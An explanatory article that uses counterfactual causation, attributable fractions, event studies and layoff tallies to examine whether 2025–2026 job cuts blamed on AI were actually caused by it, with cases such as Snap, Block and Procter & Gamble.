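# Distinguishing Harms Caused by AI from Harms Merely Attributed to It

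## What it means to say that AI caused a job loss or other harm

Since 2023, employers have increasingly given artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting jobs. Some governments have done the same when cutting staff or grants, or when extending surveillance. An employer, official or outside observer who says that AI is the reason for a harm is making an attribution. Whether AI actually caused the harm depends on what would have happened without it. The distinction matters because well-known tallies of AI layoffs count attributions. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US outplacement firm, bases its monthly count on the reasons employers give, which are not verified causes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and people can lose work because of AI without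 anyone mentioning it.

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, announced layoffs on April 15, 2026. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 1,000 people would lose their jobs, including 16% of full-time employees, and that Snap would close more than 300 open roles. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, Spiegel (2026) told staff that "rapid advancements in artificial intelligence" let teams do less repetitive work and move faster. He pointed to small squads that had used AI tools to make progress on the Snapchat+ subscription and on advertising. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters (2026) reported that Snap also said AI generates more than 65% of its new code.

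Spiegel had other reasons for the cuts. In the same memo, he said he expected to reduce annual costs by more than $500 million and bring Snap closer to a net profit. The company had lost $460 million in 2025 and had already cut staff in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the Associated Press in *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its global workforce* (2026). He was also under pressure from an investor, Irenic Capital Management. Two weeks earlier, *Irenic Sends Letter to Snap Inc. Co-Founder and CEO Evan Spiegel* (2026) told him "you over-hired", comparing about 3,000 employees before COVID with more than 5,200 at the time of the letter. Irenic's presentation to investors proposed cutting 1,000 employees, according to TheWrap in *Snap Inc. Shares Jump Over 13%*.

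Spiegel's account is accurate as a description if AI tools let the remaining staff do work that used to take more people. But AI caused the cuts only if Snap would have kept at least some of those 1,000 people without it. The code figure is decent evidence that Snap's engineers use AI heavily, but poor evidence of whom Snap would otherwise have kept, since the company was losing money and had an impatient shareholder.

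### The counterfactual test

Under the legal "but-for" test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as the dominant test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Philosophers have built theories of causation on the same idea, the best known being David Lewis's 1973 account. The encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts his view that a cause is "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. An AI-caused harm is therefore one that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had AI been absent and everything else the same. The test works equally well for other possible causes, such as a canceled grant or a new monitoring program.

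AI may cause only some of the job losses in a layoff. If Snap would have cut 700 jobs without AI, then AI caused 300 of the 1,000 losses, regardless of what reasons Spiegel gave or how sincere he was. If Snap would instead have made the same 1,000 cuts a year later without AI, then those employees lost a year of work because of AI, which is a real harm but not the one that a headline about 1,000 lost jobs suggests.

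Snap would probably have made a sizable cut even without AI. Its largest recent round, a fifth of the workforce, came in August 2022 (The Next Web, *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work*, 2026), three months before the release of ChatGPT. But it is harder to tell what would have happened in 2026 without AI, because the rival explanation, pressure from the fund Irenic Capital Management, also involves AI. Irenic held up Block, a payments company that had just shed 40% of its staff "by adopting AI", as an example to follow. The fund might have asked for the same 1,000 job cuts even if Block had had no AI to adopt. It also held up Meta's "Year of Efficiency", which it credited with shrinking that company's workforce by about 25%, and it did not mention AI as a reason for those cuts.

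This points to a weakness in the phrase "without AI". It can mean that Snap alone had no AI tools while its competitors kept theirs, in which case Snap might have lost ground and cut more deeply. It can also mean that nobody had them, so that no investor could point to Block. Epidemiologists ran into the same difficulty long ago with a measure called the attributable fraction, the share of a disease that they ascribe to one risk factor. Applied to layoffs, the formula would be:

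(cuts that happened − cuts that would have happened without AI) ÷ cuts that happened

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argued that the fraction of a harm attributed to a cause has no clear meaning until someone specifies how the cause would be removed. Her example was deaths from obesity. Better diets, liposuction and a famine would all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on mortality. Anyone estimating the jobs lost to AI likewise needs to specify whether the alternative is one firm without AI or a whole economy without it.

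### Causes that overlap

Even with a clear alternative, the but-for test gives odd answers when a harm has more than one cause. Suppose the savings from AI were enough on their own to make Spiegel cut 1,000 jobs, and pressure from investors was too. Removing either one would not have prevented the cuts, so by the but-for test neither caused them. That answer must be incomplete, and courts do not accept it. When two culpable people each do something sufficient for a harm, Anglo-American law holds both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in law. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination and distinguish them from preemption, where one cause produces the harm before the other can operate. If a firm plans to replace its call center with software in June but runs out of money and closes it in March, its finances caused the job losses, even though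 AI would have eliminated the same jobs in June.

In the overdetermined case, the but-for answer is still the useful one for counting jobs, because removing AI would have saved none. But an employer who blames AI for a cut that would have happened anyway has not necessarily lied. *Unraveling Causality*, a paper on epidemiological methods, separates the question "what if?" from the question "why does it happen?". An executive explaining a layoff is answering the second and can honestly cite AI as a sufficient reason, even when an economist answering the first can honestly estimate AI's effect at zero.

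The opposite complication, in which no single cause is enough by itself, is probably more common. AI may make it possible to run a team with fewer people, while financial losses make managers willing to cut jobs. *The causal pie model*, an introduction to this way of thinking for biologists, uses the example of a household lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. If any of these is removed, the lamp goes out, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and their shares add up to 500%.

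The same arithmetic applies to layoffs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cuts needed only AI, 300 needed only investor pressure, and 600 needed both. Without AI, 700 of the cuts disappear. Without the pressure, 900 disappear. AI's share is therefore 70% and the investors' share 90%, and both figures are correct even though they add up to 160%. Levine notes that attributable fractions worked out one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%. Some methods force the total to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by giving weights to combinations of causes. In the example, that would mean 10% for AI alone, 30% for pressure alone, and 60% for the two together, with the 60% left undivided. A claim that AI accounts for 20% of layoffs and other things for the remaining 80% therefore depends on a choice, stated or not, about how to count layoffs that needed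 both AI and something else.

### How AI can cost someone a job

When people disagree about whether AI caused a layoff, they often agree on the facts but not on which links between AI and the job loss should count as causes. The simplest link is that AI does the work the employees used to do. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester gave Salesforce's removal of 4,000 customer support jobs as an example in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in August 2026.

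More often, AI takes over parts of many jobs. A team then gets more done and the employer needs fewer people, as Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder, said when explaining why he cut 4,000 workers in February 2026. This can also happen without layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the same newspaper that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, although she did not find the big layoff announcements very credible. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives likewise see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring.

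Managers can also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Block is also an example of this. Fortune (2026) reported that its leaders chose between restructuring paths, one of which was a single "bold, decisive" cut to match where they believed the world was heading. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and has named AI among the reasons. A target that far off must rest at least partly on what managers think AI will be able to do. The immediate cause of an anticipatory cut is a belief about AI, and the jobs may stay lost even if that belief turns out to be false.

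Companies may also cut jobs to help pay for AI equipment and development, which are expensive. Atlassian, a software company, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund" more investment in AI. That explanation could be true even if AI did none of the work those people had done.

AI can cause job losses at a firm that doesn't use it. If a translation agency's clients switch to a chatbot, the agency's translators lose their jobs because of the clients' use of AI. AI can also determine who loses a job when a person has decided how many jobs to cut. Suppose a finance director orders a 10% reduction and software ranks the staff. The ranking may be the only reason that one employee lost her job and her colleague kept his, but the same number of jobs would have been lost if a human had done the ranking. Similarly, an official may set a savings target and use AI to choose which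 grants to cancel.

That leaves the route on which AI is only the excuse.

A narrow definition counts a job as lost to AI only if AI in use at the employer has taken over work or reduced the labor required to do it. A broad definition counts every job loss that would not have happened without AI, however AI led to it.

| Route | What happens without AI | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
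| AI does the work | The worker stays | Yes | Yes |
| Staff become more productive and the firm hires fewer | The firm fills the posts | Yes | Yes |
| Managers cut in anticipation | No cut, or a later one | No | Yes |
| Payroll shrinks to pay for AI equipment | The money stays in payroll, unless another project takes it | No | Yes |
| Customers move to AI products | Demand holds up and the jobs remain | No | Yes |
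| AI selects who goes, someone else sets the total | The same number go, but different people | No | Yes for the person, no for the total |
| AI is only the excuse | The same cuts | No | No |

Much of the public disagreement is about the middle rows. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, told The Irish Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that the firms announcing AI layoffs were automating much work. He was doubting that the layoffs meet the narrow definition. *AI Layoffs Tracker*, Lee's running list of technology layoffs, includes cuts made to fund AI investment or to respond to AI's disruption of the market, provided the company or the press attributed them to AI. Even if Frey is right, most of the layoffs on Lee's list could still meet the broad definition.

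Asking what difference AI made leads to a broad definition of causation, which can make the resulting figure less informative. Levine observes that widening the definition of a risk factor raises its attributable fraction while often telling scientists less about the disease. In her extreme case, being over 15 "explains" 100% of breast cancer. A broad definition can likewise include AI's indirect effects on jobs. Several software companies cut staff in 2026 after their share prices fell in a sell-off triggered by AI. If investors' fears about AI lowered the price, and the low price led to the layoffs, the broad definition counts those layoffs as caused by AI. Any broad figure needs to be accompanied by an account of how AI led to the losses, because retraining might help someone whose tasks AI has taken over but does nothing about a company's decision to buy chips.

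A board might want to cut jobs for years but dare to do it only once it can cite AI as a respectable explanation. Those jobs would have survived without AI, so AI made a difference, though only as an excuse. It seems wrong to call this displacement by AI, yet the but-for test alone does not rule it out.

### What "AI washing" means

Falsely blaming AI is usually called "AI washing", but the term first became known as a name for misleading claims about using AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for telling clients they were using AI in ways they were not. The firms agreed to pay $400,000 in total (SEC, 2024). The agency called this AI washing. Blass, Kelly and Osnato (2024), in *SEC Fines Two Investment Advisers for “AI Washing”*, compare it with "greenwashing", the older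 practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a business is. Some researchers still use the term in this sense. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines it around inflated claims about AI in products, services and company strategy, such as selling a simple rule-based program as "AI-powered".

By early 2026 the term "AI washing" had spread to layoffs, where it means presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", alongside some real displacement. His wording implies a counterfactual test, which is whether the company would have made the cuts without AI. Within weeks Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions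 of AI-Washing* (2026) applied the term to Block. One announcement can involve both senses of the term, since a firm that credits AI for a layoff is also advertising how well its AI works. False attribution is broader than AI washing because it also includes sincere mistakes, such as a manager overrating the software or a reporter guessing wrong about the cause.

### Four possible cases

A count of job losses blamed on AI can differ from the number AI caused, because employers may cite AI when it was not the cause or fail to mention it when it was. Suppose one firm cuts 100 jobs and blames AI for all of them, but would have cut 80 anyway. A second firm announces nothing and leaves 40 posts unfilled because its staff now get more done with AI. A count based on announcements would be 100, but AI eliminated 60 positions, 20 at the first firm and 40 at the second.

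| | AI was a cause | AI was not a cause |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cited** | Correct attribution: 20 jobs | False attribution: 80 jobs |
| **AI not cited** | Missed attribution: 40 jobs | All other job losses |

A tally of announcements comes to 100 job losses. AI actually caused 60, with 20 at the first firm and 40 at the second. Only 20 job losses are counted in both figures.

The tally of 100 exceeds the true effect of 60 by only 40 because its errors partly cancel: it contains 80 jobs that it shouldn't and omits 40 that it should include. Had the second firm left 80 posts unfilled, the true effect would have been 100 and the tally would have matched it, even though four in five of the jobs on it were wrongly included. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. The people affected by the 40 omitted job losses are also hard to find, because they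 are applicants who would have got an offer and most of them will never know it.

A simulation can show what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe in a real economy. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a job market in which AI "workers" compete with people for openings, and compares each run with a matching run that has no AI. With AI priced at 70% of the human wage, firms dismissed about 22 people per run, but human employment ended only 12.2 workers lower than without AI, partly because most of those dismissed found new jobs. When the model made dismissals impossible, AI still reduced human employment by 5.0 workers, by winning openings that humans would otherwise have filled. Allowing dismissals added the other 7.2. These sizes depend on the model's assumptions, especially the low price of AI, but they show that counting layoffs in that simulated economy would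 have mismeasured the jobs lost to AI, giving about 22 instead of 12.2 with dismissals allowed and zero instead of 5.0 with dismissals banned.

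## Why employers cite AI, and why they sometimes avoid doing so

Most layoffs have several causes, and which ones an employer mentions depends partly on the audience. A company that tells investors it hired too many people, or that customers are buying less, is admitting to a mistake or a weak business. If it says instead that AI lets a smaller team do the same work, the same layoff looks like good management. Staff, customers, unions and regulators may react quite differently to the AI explanation.

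### The appeal to investors

The consultancy Oxford Economics made this argument in a research briefing on January 7, 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, its economists suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past over-hiring. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, gave Rogelberg a similar account. She thought companies were blaming AI for margins and revenue they had lost by responding badly to cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. Companies may also have a political motive, since one hurt by tariffs can blame AI without criticizing the government that imposed them.

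Companies that have spent heavily on AI also need to show a return. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements that US public companies made over five years. Announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs rose together. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, argues that cutting payroll is a quick way for managers to produce the return they promised. Some firms cut staff first, to free up money for AI. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, said that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any workforce reduction.

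Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI*, describes chief executives who attribute layoffs to AI because doing so motivates the remaining staff to adopt the technology.

Sam Altman's remark in February 2026 that some companies were AI washing is often quoted as confirmation of this. But he also said that he didn't know the percentage and that he expected real displacement to become "palpable" within a few years. As the head of OpenAI, he has reasons to lean either way, because his company benefits if people think AI is powerful but suffers if they blame it for unemployment. His remark is fair evidence that both AI washing and real displacement happen, but not of how often.

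### What managers admit in a survey

The most direct evidence of motive comes from a commercial poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, which Resume.org, a résumé-building platform, conducted in December 2025 and announced in *The Great Turnover* (2026). According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. HRTech Edge, a trade site, made the stronger claim that they do so "even when financial constraints are the primary driver". These are different admissions, because a manager who emphasizes AI over money when both contributed has not said anything false.

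Only 9% of the same managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and 45% reported little or no impact. Since 59% emphasize AI, between 4% and 45% of the managers must do so despite having seen little or no impact from it, assuming all 1,000 answered both questions. Hiring managers also rarely write the announcements that shareholders read, and "stakeholders" could mean a manager's own team. The poll is decent evidence that many managers find AI easier to talk about than money, but it doesn't measure how many layoffs they have misdescribed.

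### The productivity argument

Oxford Economics' second argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a firm dismisses a tenth of its staff and AI keeps output level, output per remaining worker rises by 11%. If enough firms did this, national productivity growth should speed up, but Oxford Economics found that it generally wasn't doing so. Productivity growth had recently slowed, which the economists thought looked more like an ordinary business cycle than an AI boom.

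Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, reads the US data differently. He calculated that productivity rose 2.7% in 2025 and attributed part of the increase to AI, Rogelberg reported. Ma points to evidence that remote work and downsizing in sectors such as technology explain more of the increase since 2021 than AI does. Oxford Economics itself accepted that new technologies often take years to raise productivity.

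A bigger problem with using this argument to judge employers' honesty is that they attributed too few job cuts to AI to noticeably affect national productivity figures. Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. That was about 0.3% of all job losses over the period, since 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs in any given month. Slow productivity growth is a good reason to doubt that AI was displacing workers en masse in 2025, but the figures would look about the same whether all of these employers' claims were true or all were false.

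### Whether share prices reward the AI explanation

If executives cite AI to please investors, it is natural to check whether investors are pleased. A raw share price is a poor guide, because the whole market may have risen or fallen that day. Economists use an event study instead, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news and subtracts that from how it did move. The difference is the abnormal return:

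abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily drift apart from the market. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, so that the event can't distort them. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), for example, uses 120 trading days that end ten days before the period under study. If a share has a β of 1.5 and no drift, and the market rises 2% on the day of a layoff announcement, the share would ordinarily rise 3%. If it actually rises 4%, the abnormal return is 1%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to include the effects of a slow reaction or an early leak. They then average across companies, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows for fined banks, so that unrelated news about any one company matters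 less.

Ma and his colleagues found that stock returns after AI layoff announcements averaged close to zero, and were negative or near zero for more than half of the announcements. Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception. A few months earlier, Goldman Sachs analysts had found that shares fell by 2% on average at companies that gave "benign" reasons for layoffs, such as restructuring driven by automation, according to Fortune (2025).

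The figure that got more attention came from a CNBC tally in May 2026 of 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) recounts that 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price on May 15. Unlike an event study, the tally mixes periods of very different lengths, since Salesforce announced its cuts in September 2025 and Nike in January 2026. It also compares raw prices without adjusting for the market or the industry. Salesforce's 32% fall, for instance, spans a sell-off that hit software companies generally. And 13 out of 23 is close to half. A fair coin tossed 23 times comes up heads at least 13 times in about a third of attempts.

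So AI layoffs do not reliably lift share prices, but citing AI may still help an employer. An event study compares an announcement with no announcement, whereas an executive who has already decided on the layoff is comparing one explanation with another. If admitting to over-hiring would have lowered the company's value by 3% and citing AI leaves it unchanged, then citing AI gains the company three percentage points even though the abnormal return is zero. Measuring that gain would require comparing similar layoffs with different stated reasons, which is difficult because companies don't choose their reasons at random.

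A weak reaction may also mean that investors have stopped believing the explanation. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that firms once announced "phantom layoffs" that never took place, because markets used to reward layoff news. Share prices stopped rising once investors realized what was happening. The AI explanation could lose its effect in the same way. Ma prefers another interpretation, that these layoffs carry hidden costs that cancel the savings. The main one is that staff who fear for their jobs resist the tools. An average reaction near zero is consistent with both interpretations.

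### Executives who believe what they say

Some executives who credit AI may believe what they say. Cappelli advises reading past the headline, because companies often write only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said. He thinks they say it because investors want to hear it, but the hope may also be sincere. Ma and his colleagues analyzed how managers talked about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly sessions in which executives answer analysts' questions. The managers' tone was consistently optimistic and had no significant relationship to how productive their firms were.

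That pattern is consistent with executives being sincerely enthusiastic but wrong, but an earnings call is also where they have the most reason to sound enthusiastic. Their spending on AI is better evidence of belief, since few managers would spend so much on a technology they privately thought useless. However, that spending also gives them a reason to claim results.

In a study that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, nearly 90% of the senior executives surveyed in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia said AI had had no impact on employment over the previous three years, according to Rogelberg. Most of those executives probably run companies that never blamed a layoff on AI, so the result isn't good evidence that executives privately contradict their public claims.

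An executive who honestly blames AI for job cuts can still be wrong about the cause, so sincerity is weaker evidence than it may seem. Evidence that an employer had a motive to cite AI also doesn't rule out AI as the cause.

### The change of language in 2026

In November 2025, Colvin (2025) wrote in Fortune that chief executives were becoming bolder about replacing workers with AI, and that big-company culture was shifting in what was acceptable, "and even virtuous", to say out loud. Axios' *Why CEOs' AI hype isn't landing with employees* (2026) reported that by February 2026 executives were having trouble getting the message across to their own employees while still "flexing in front of investors", and warned that job losses could turn AI into an election issue.

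On August 20, Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) described executives becoming less bold about linking layoffs to AI. A year earlier, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had explained a smaller support team by saying "I need less heads". Now Etsy's Kruti Patel Goyal said that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Patreon's Jack Conte said that he had not made his 20% reduction out of a belief that AI could replace humans. Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company eliminated in July. All three added that AI was changing how their companies worked or what skills they needed.

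Public opinion is the most likely reason. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that month, 61% of US adults thought AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas told Axios that a reputation for working hard to replace employees with software can "taint a company". It can also upset the employees who remain. Ma and his colleagues found that sentiment toward AI in Glassdoor employee reviews fell sharply after companies announced AI layoffs.

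Companies that sell AI also softened their language. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies could use AI to accomplish more instead of laying people off. A year earlier, he had predicted that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Tech Brew left open whether he and OpenAI's Sam Altman had changed their minds or were trying to limit the damage as public opinion turned against AI.

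The August denials are narrower than they sound. Coleman's statement rules out AI taking over the eliminated jobs, but it would still be true if Microsoft had cut those jobs to pay for AI equipment. Etsy went further and denied that AI drove the cuts. Yet according to Quasa's summary in *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026), Etsy's letter to staff says that AI is changing the skills the company needs, and that it redesigned roles and assessed employees against the new requirements. If AI changed the requirements, it may have determined who left even if it had no effect on how many. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company deliberately chose the wording to acknowledge "those two truths".

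Three companies are also too few to show a trend across the economy. In July, employers cited AI more often than any other reason for US job cuts, for the fifth month in a row.

### What a false statement costs

When job cuts had little to do with AI, an employer gains by over-claiming, or exaggerating AI's role, if the extra approval from investors outweighs the goodwill lost elsewhere and the risk of exposure. When AI did cause the cuts, the employer gains by under-claiming if the goodwill it protects outweighs the investor approval it gives up and the risk of exposure. That risk is usually low in both cases, because outsiders can't see what the company would have done without AI.

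Employers can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to investors with little risk. Securities law can punish misleading statements, but investors can't learn much from whether costs fall afterwards, because payroll costs fall after a layoff whether or not AI was involved. Employees are harder to mislead, since they know whether software now does their former colleagues' work or whether they do it themselves. Customers and politicians know much less, and a company that tells them AI took the jobs risks a boycott or new regulation, so employers have reason to understate AI's role to them. Employers also have reason to understate it on official forms such as New York's layoff notices, where they gain little by ticking the box for automation.

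We would therefore expect over-claiming from listed companies with disappointing sales or too many staff, especially those that have spent heavily on AI or sell it. Under-claiming should be more common at healthy businesses with strong unions, or with customers who dislike AI. Etsy and Patreon fit the second description fairly well, because they depend on people who make crafts and art, many of whom see AI as a threat. Microsoft fits the pattern badly, because it sells AI and has every reason to advertise what the technology can do, yet it issued a denial. Perhaps a company that large worries more about governments than about giving investors one more demonstration of AI.

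These predictions assume that a company can tell each audience something different. But messages to staff leak and employees follow earnings calls, as Axios points out. A company that has to satisfy everyone with one statement will do better with a vague truth, such as "AI is changing how we work," than with a lie.

Evidence of under-claiming is thin. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 recently laid-off US workers by Resume Genius, another résumé company. In the poll, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed to their layoff, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. The remaining 31% only suspected it. Some of them are surely right, but a dismissed worker usually can't see what the employer would have done without AI either, and months of headlines about AI layoffs make it easy to suspect.

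Employers can also leave AI's effect unmentioned without trying to hide it, because unfilled jobs, unlike layoffs, rarely require an explanation.

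## Counting the reasons employers give: announcements, legal notices and surveys

US employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers about automation on the layoff notices they file, and none blamed it in the first year. When researchers surveyed executives confidentially, more than 90% said AI had had no effect on employment at their firms. These answers could differ a good deal even if everyone was honest, because different people gave them, to different audiences and about different things.

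### Announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. A chief executive or press office usually makes the announcement, to an audience of investors, staff, customers and reporters. The firm's count includes cuts that employers may carry out over several years, or never.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) mixes causes with descriptions in its list of reasons for job cuts. For November 2025, it lists 20,217 cuts under restructuring, 17,140 under closings, 15,755 under market and economic conditions, 6,280 under AI and 2,061 under tariffs. "Restructuring" describes what an employer did, while "AI" and "tariffs" are reasons for doing it. Cuts at a company that restructures around AI could therefore be listed under either "restructuring" or "AI".

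Challenger seems to count each cut under only one reason. *Human Resources Director* adds the AI cuts for November 2026 to those blamed on the economy and gets 61% of the month's total, which makes sense only if no cut is in both groups. A layoff that would not have happened without both AI and weak sales is therefore counted under one or the other, depending on how the employer worded the announcement and how Challenger's staff read it.

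Employers first cited AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. They cited it for 12,742 cuts in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI overtakes all other reasons for US job cuts* (2026). From January to November 2026, they cited it for 142,393 of 692,510 cuts (21%), bringing the total since 2023 to 214,218.

AI's share was only about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025. Part of the increase since then came from a decline in the cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Those cuts made up 293,753 of the 2025 total and had largely ended by 2026. Without them, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6%, so most of the increase came from employers citing AI for far more jobs than a year earlier.

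How often employers cited AI varied from month to month. AI became the most-cited reason for job cuts in March and still was in May (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*). It stayed the most-cited reason through July, but then almost no announcements cited it until November.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
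| January to April | 49,135 | 12,284 |
| May | 38,579 | 38,579 |
| June and July | 24,999 | 12,500 |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,896 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

May and November together accounted for 42% of the year's total. Employers attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October and more than 16 times as many in November. The jump is more likely to have come from a few large employers happening to publish their plans in November than from a sixteenfold rise in AI's actual effect on jobs.

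### Two companies and one month's total

One of those employers was Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio. According to the November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, 14,503 more than in November 2025, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, an increase of 14,410. These figures suggest that Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 added about 14,000 cuts to the count, since a single plan of that size would explain both increases.

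The same comparison works for Allstate, an Illinois-based insurer that cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Announced cuts rose by 5,062 in insurance and by 5,102 in Illinois. If Challenger put both companies' plans under AI, they account for roughly nine-tenths of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month. This is an inference from the totals, and other employers in the same industries and states may have contributed, but the numbers are unlikely to match this closely by coincidence.

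Procter & Gamble's plan also shows how much an announced cut leaves unclear. The company gave a range of 20% to 30%, so anyone counting the plan has to pick a number. It named AI as only one of its reasons and didn't say how many of the jobs it would have kept without AI. Spread evenly over four years, 14,000 cuts would be 3,500 a year, and the company could make some of them by not replacing people who retire. The tally counts all the cuts in November 2026, when the company had made few if any of them.

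Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, also pointed out that in the November figures consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. He said they were tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". That is useful information about what managers intend, and also a good description of anticipatory cuts.

### A second count, and the total number of layoffs

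Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 8% more than Challenger's total of 193,226 through the same month. The similarity suggests that both organizations counted employers' statements reliably, but it doesn't show that the statements were true.

Either figure is small compared with total job losses. Those run at 1.5 million or more a month, so the cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to November 2026 equal less than 1% of all job losses in that period, up from about 0.3% a year earlier. In one week in late November, 181,000 people made first-time claims for unemployment benefits, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). That was the lowest weekly figure since 1969, but it still exceeded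 the number of cuts blamed on AI in 11 months.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse, saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). She is right about mass replacement, but the cuts in the Challenger count would be too few to show up in that data anyway.

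The cuts in Challenger's count, for all reasons combined, amount to only about 4% of job losses. Most employers who dismiss people make no announcement that a reporter or an outplacement firm would notice. The count includes no reasons for the other 96% of losses, and AI could have played a part in some of those.

### New York's layoff notices

Federal law and some state laws require larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff. New York generally requires 90 days' notice. These notices, called WARN notices after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, are filed with a government department, and a lawyer or human resources manager usually writes them.

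In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to collect more information from employers who file layoff notices. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer who ticks it must name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). This is quite a good question about causes, because an employer with several reasons can still say that automation contributed, and an official could check the technology named.

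Nearly a year after the change, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and no employer had ticked the AI box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Giella (2026) again reported in December 2026, in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that no notice in the year after the change had cited AI. Employers attributed their closures and cuts to economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or a move.

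Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed layoff notices and had discussed adopting AI tools elsewhere, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. A manager can believe, without contradiction, that AI will shrink the workforce by 2028 and that it had nothing to do with this year's layoffs.

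None of New York's 162 filers ticked the box for AI, which suggests that employers answer a form differently from how they talk to the press, though this evidence is weaker than it first looks. Employers cited AI for about 5% of the job cuts they announced nationally in 2025. If 5% of the New York filers had also been willing to cite it, we would expect about eight ticks, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.95^162, or about 1 in 4,000. But the 5% is a share of jobs, and a few very large announcements supply much of it, so the share of employers who cite AI is probably lower. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about one in five.

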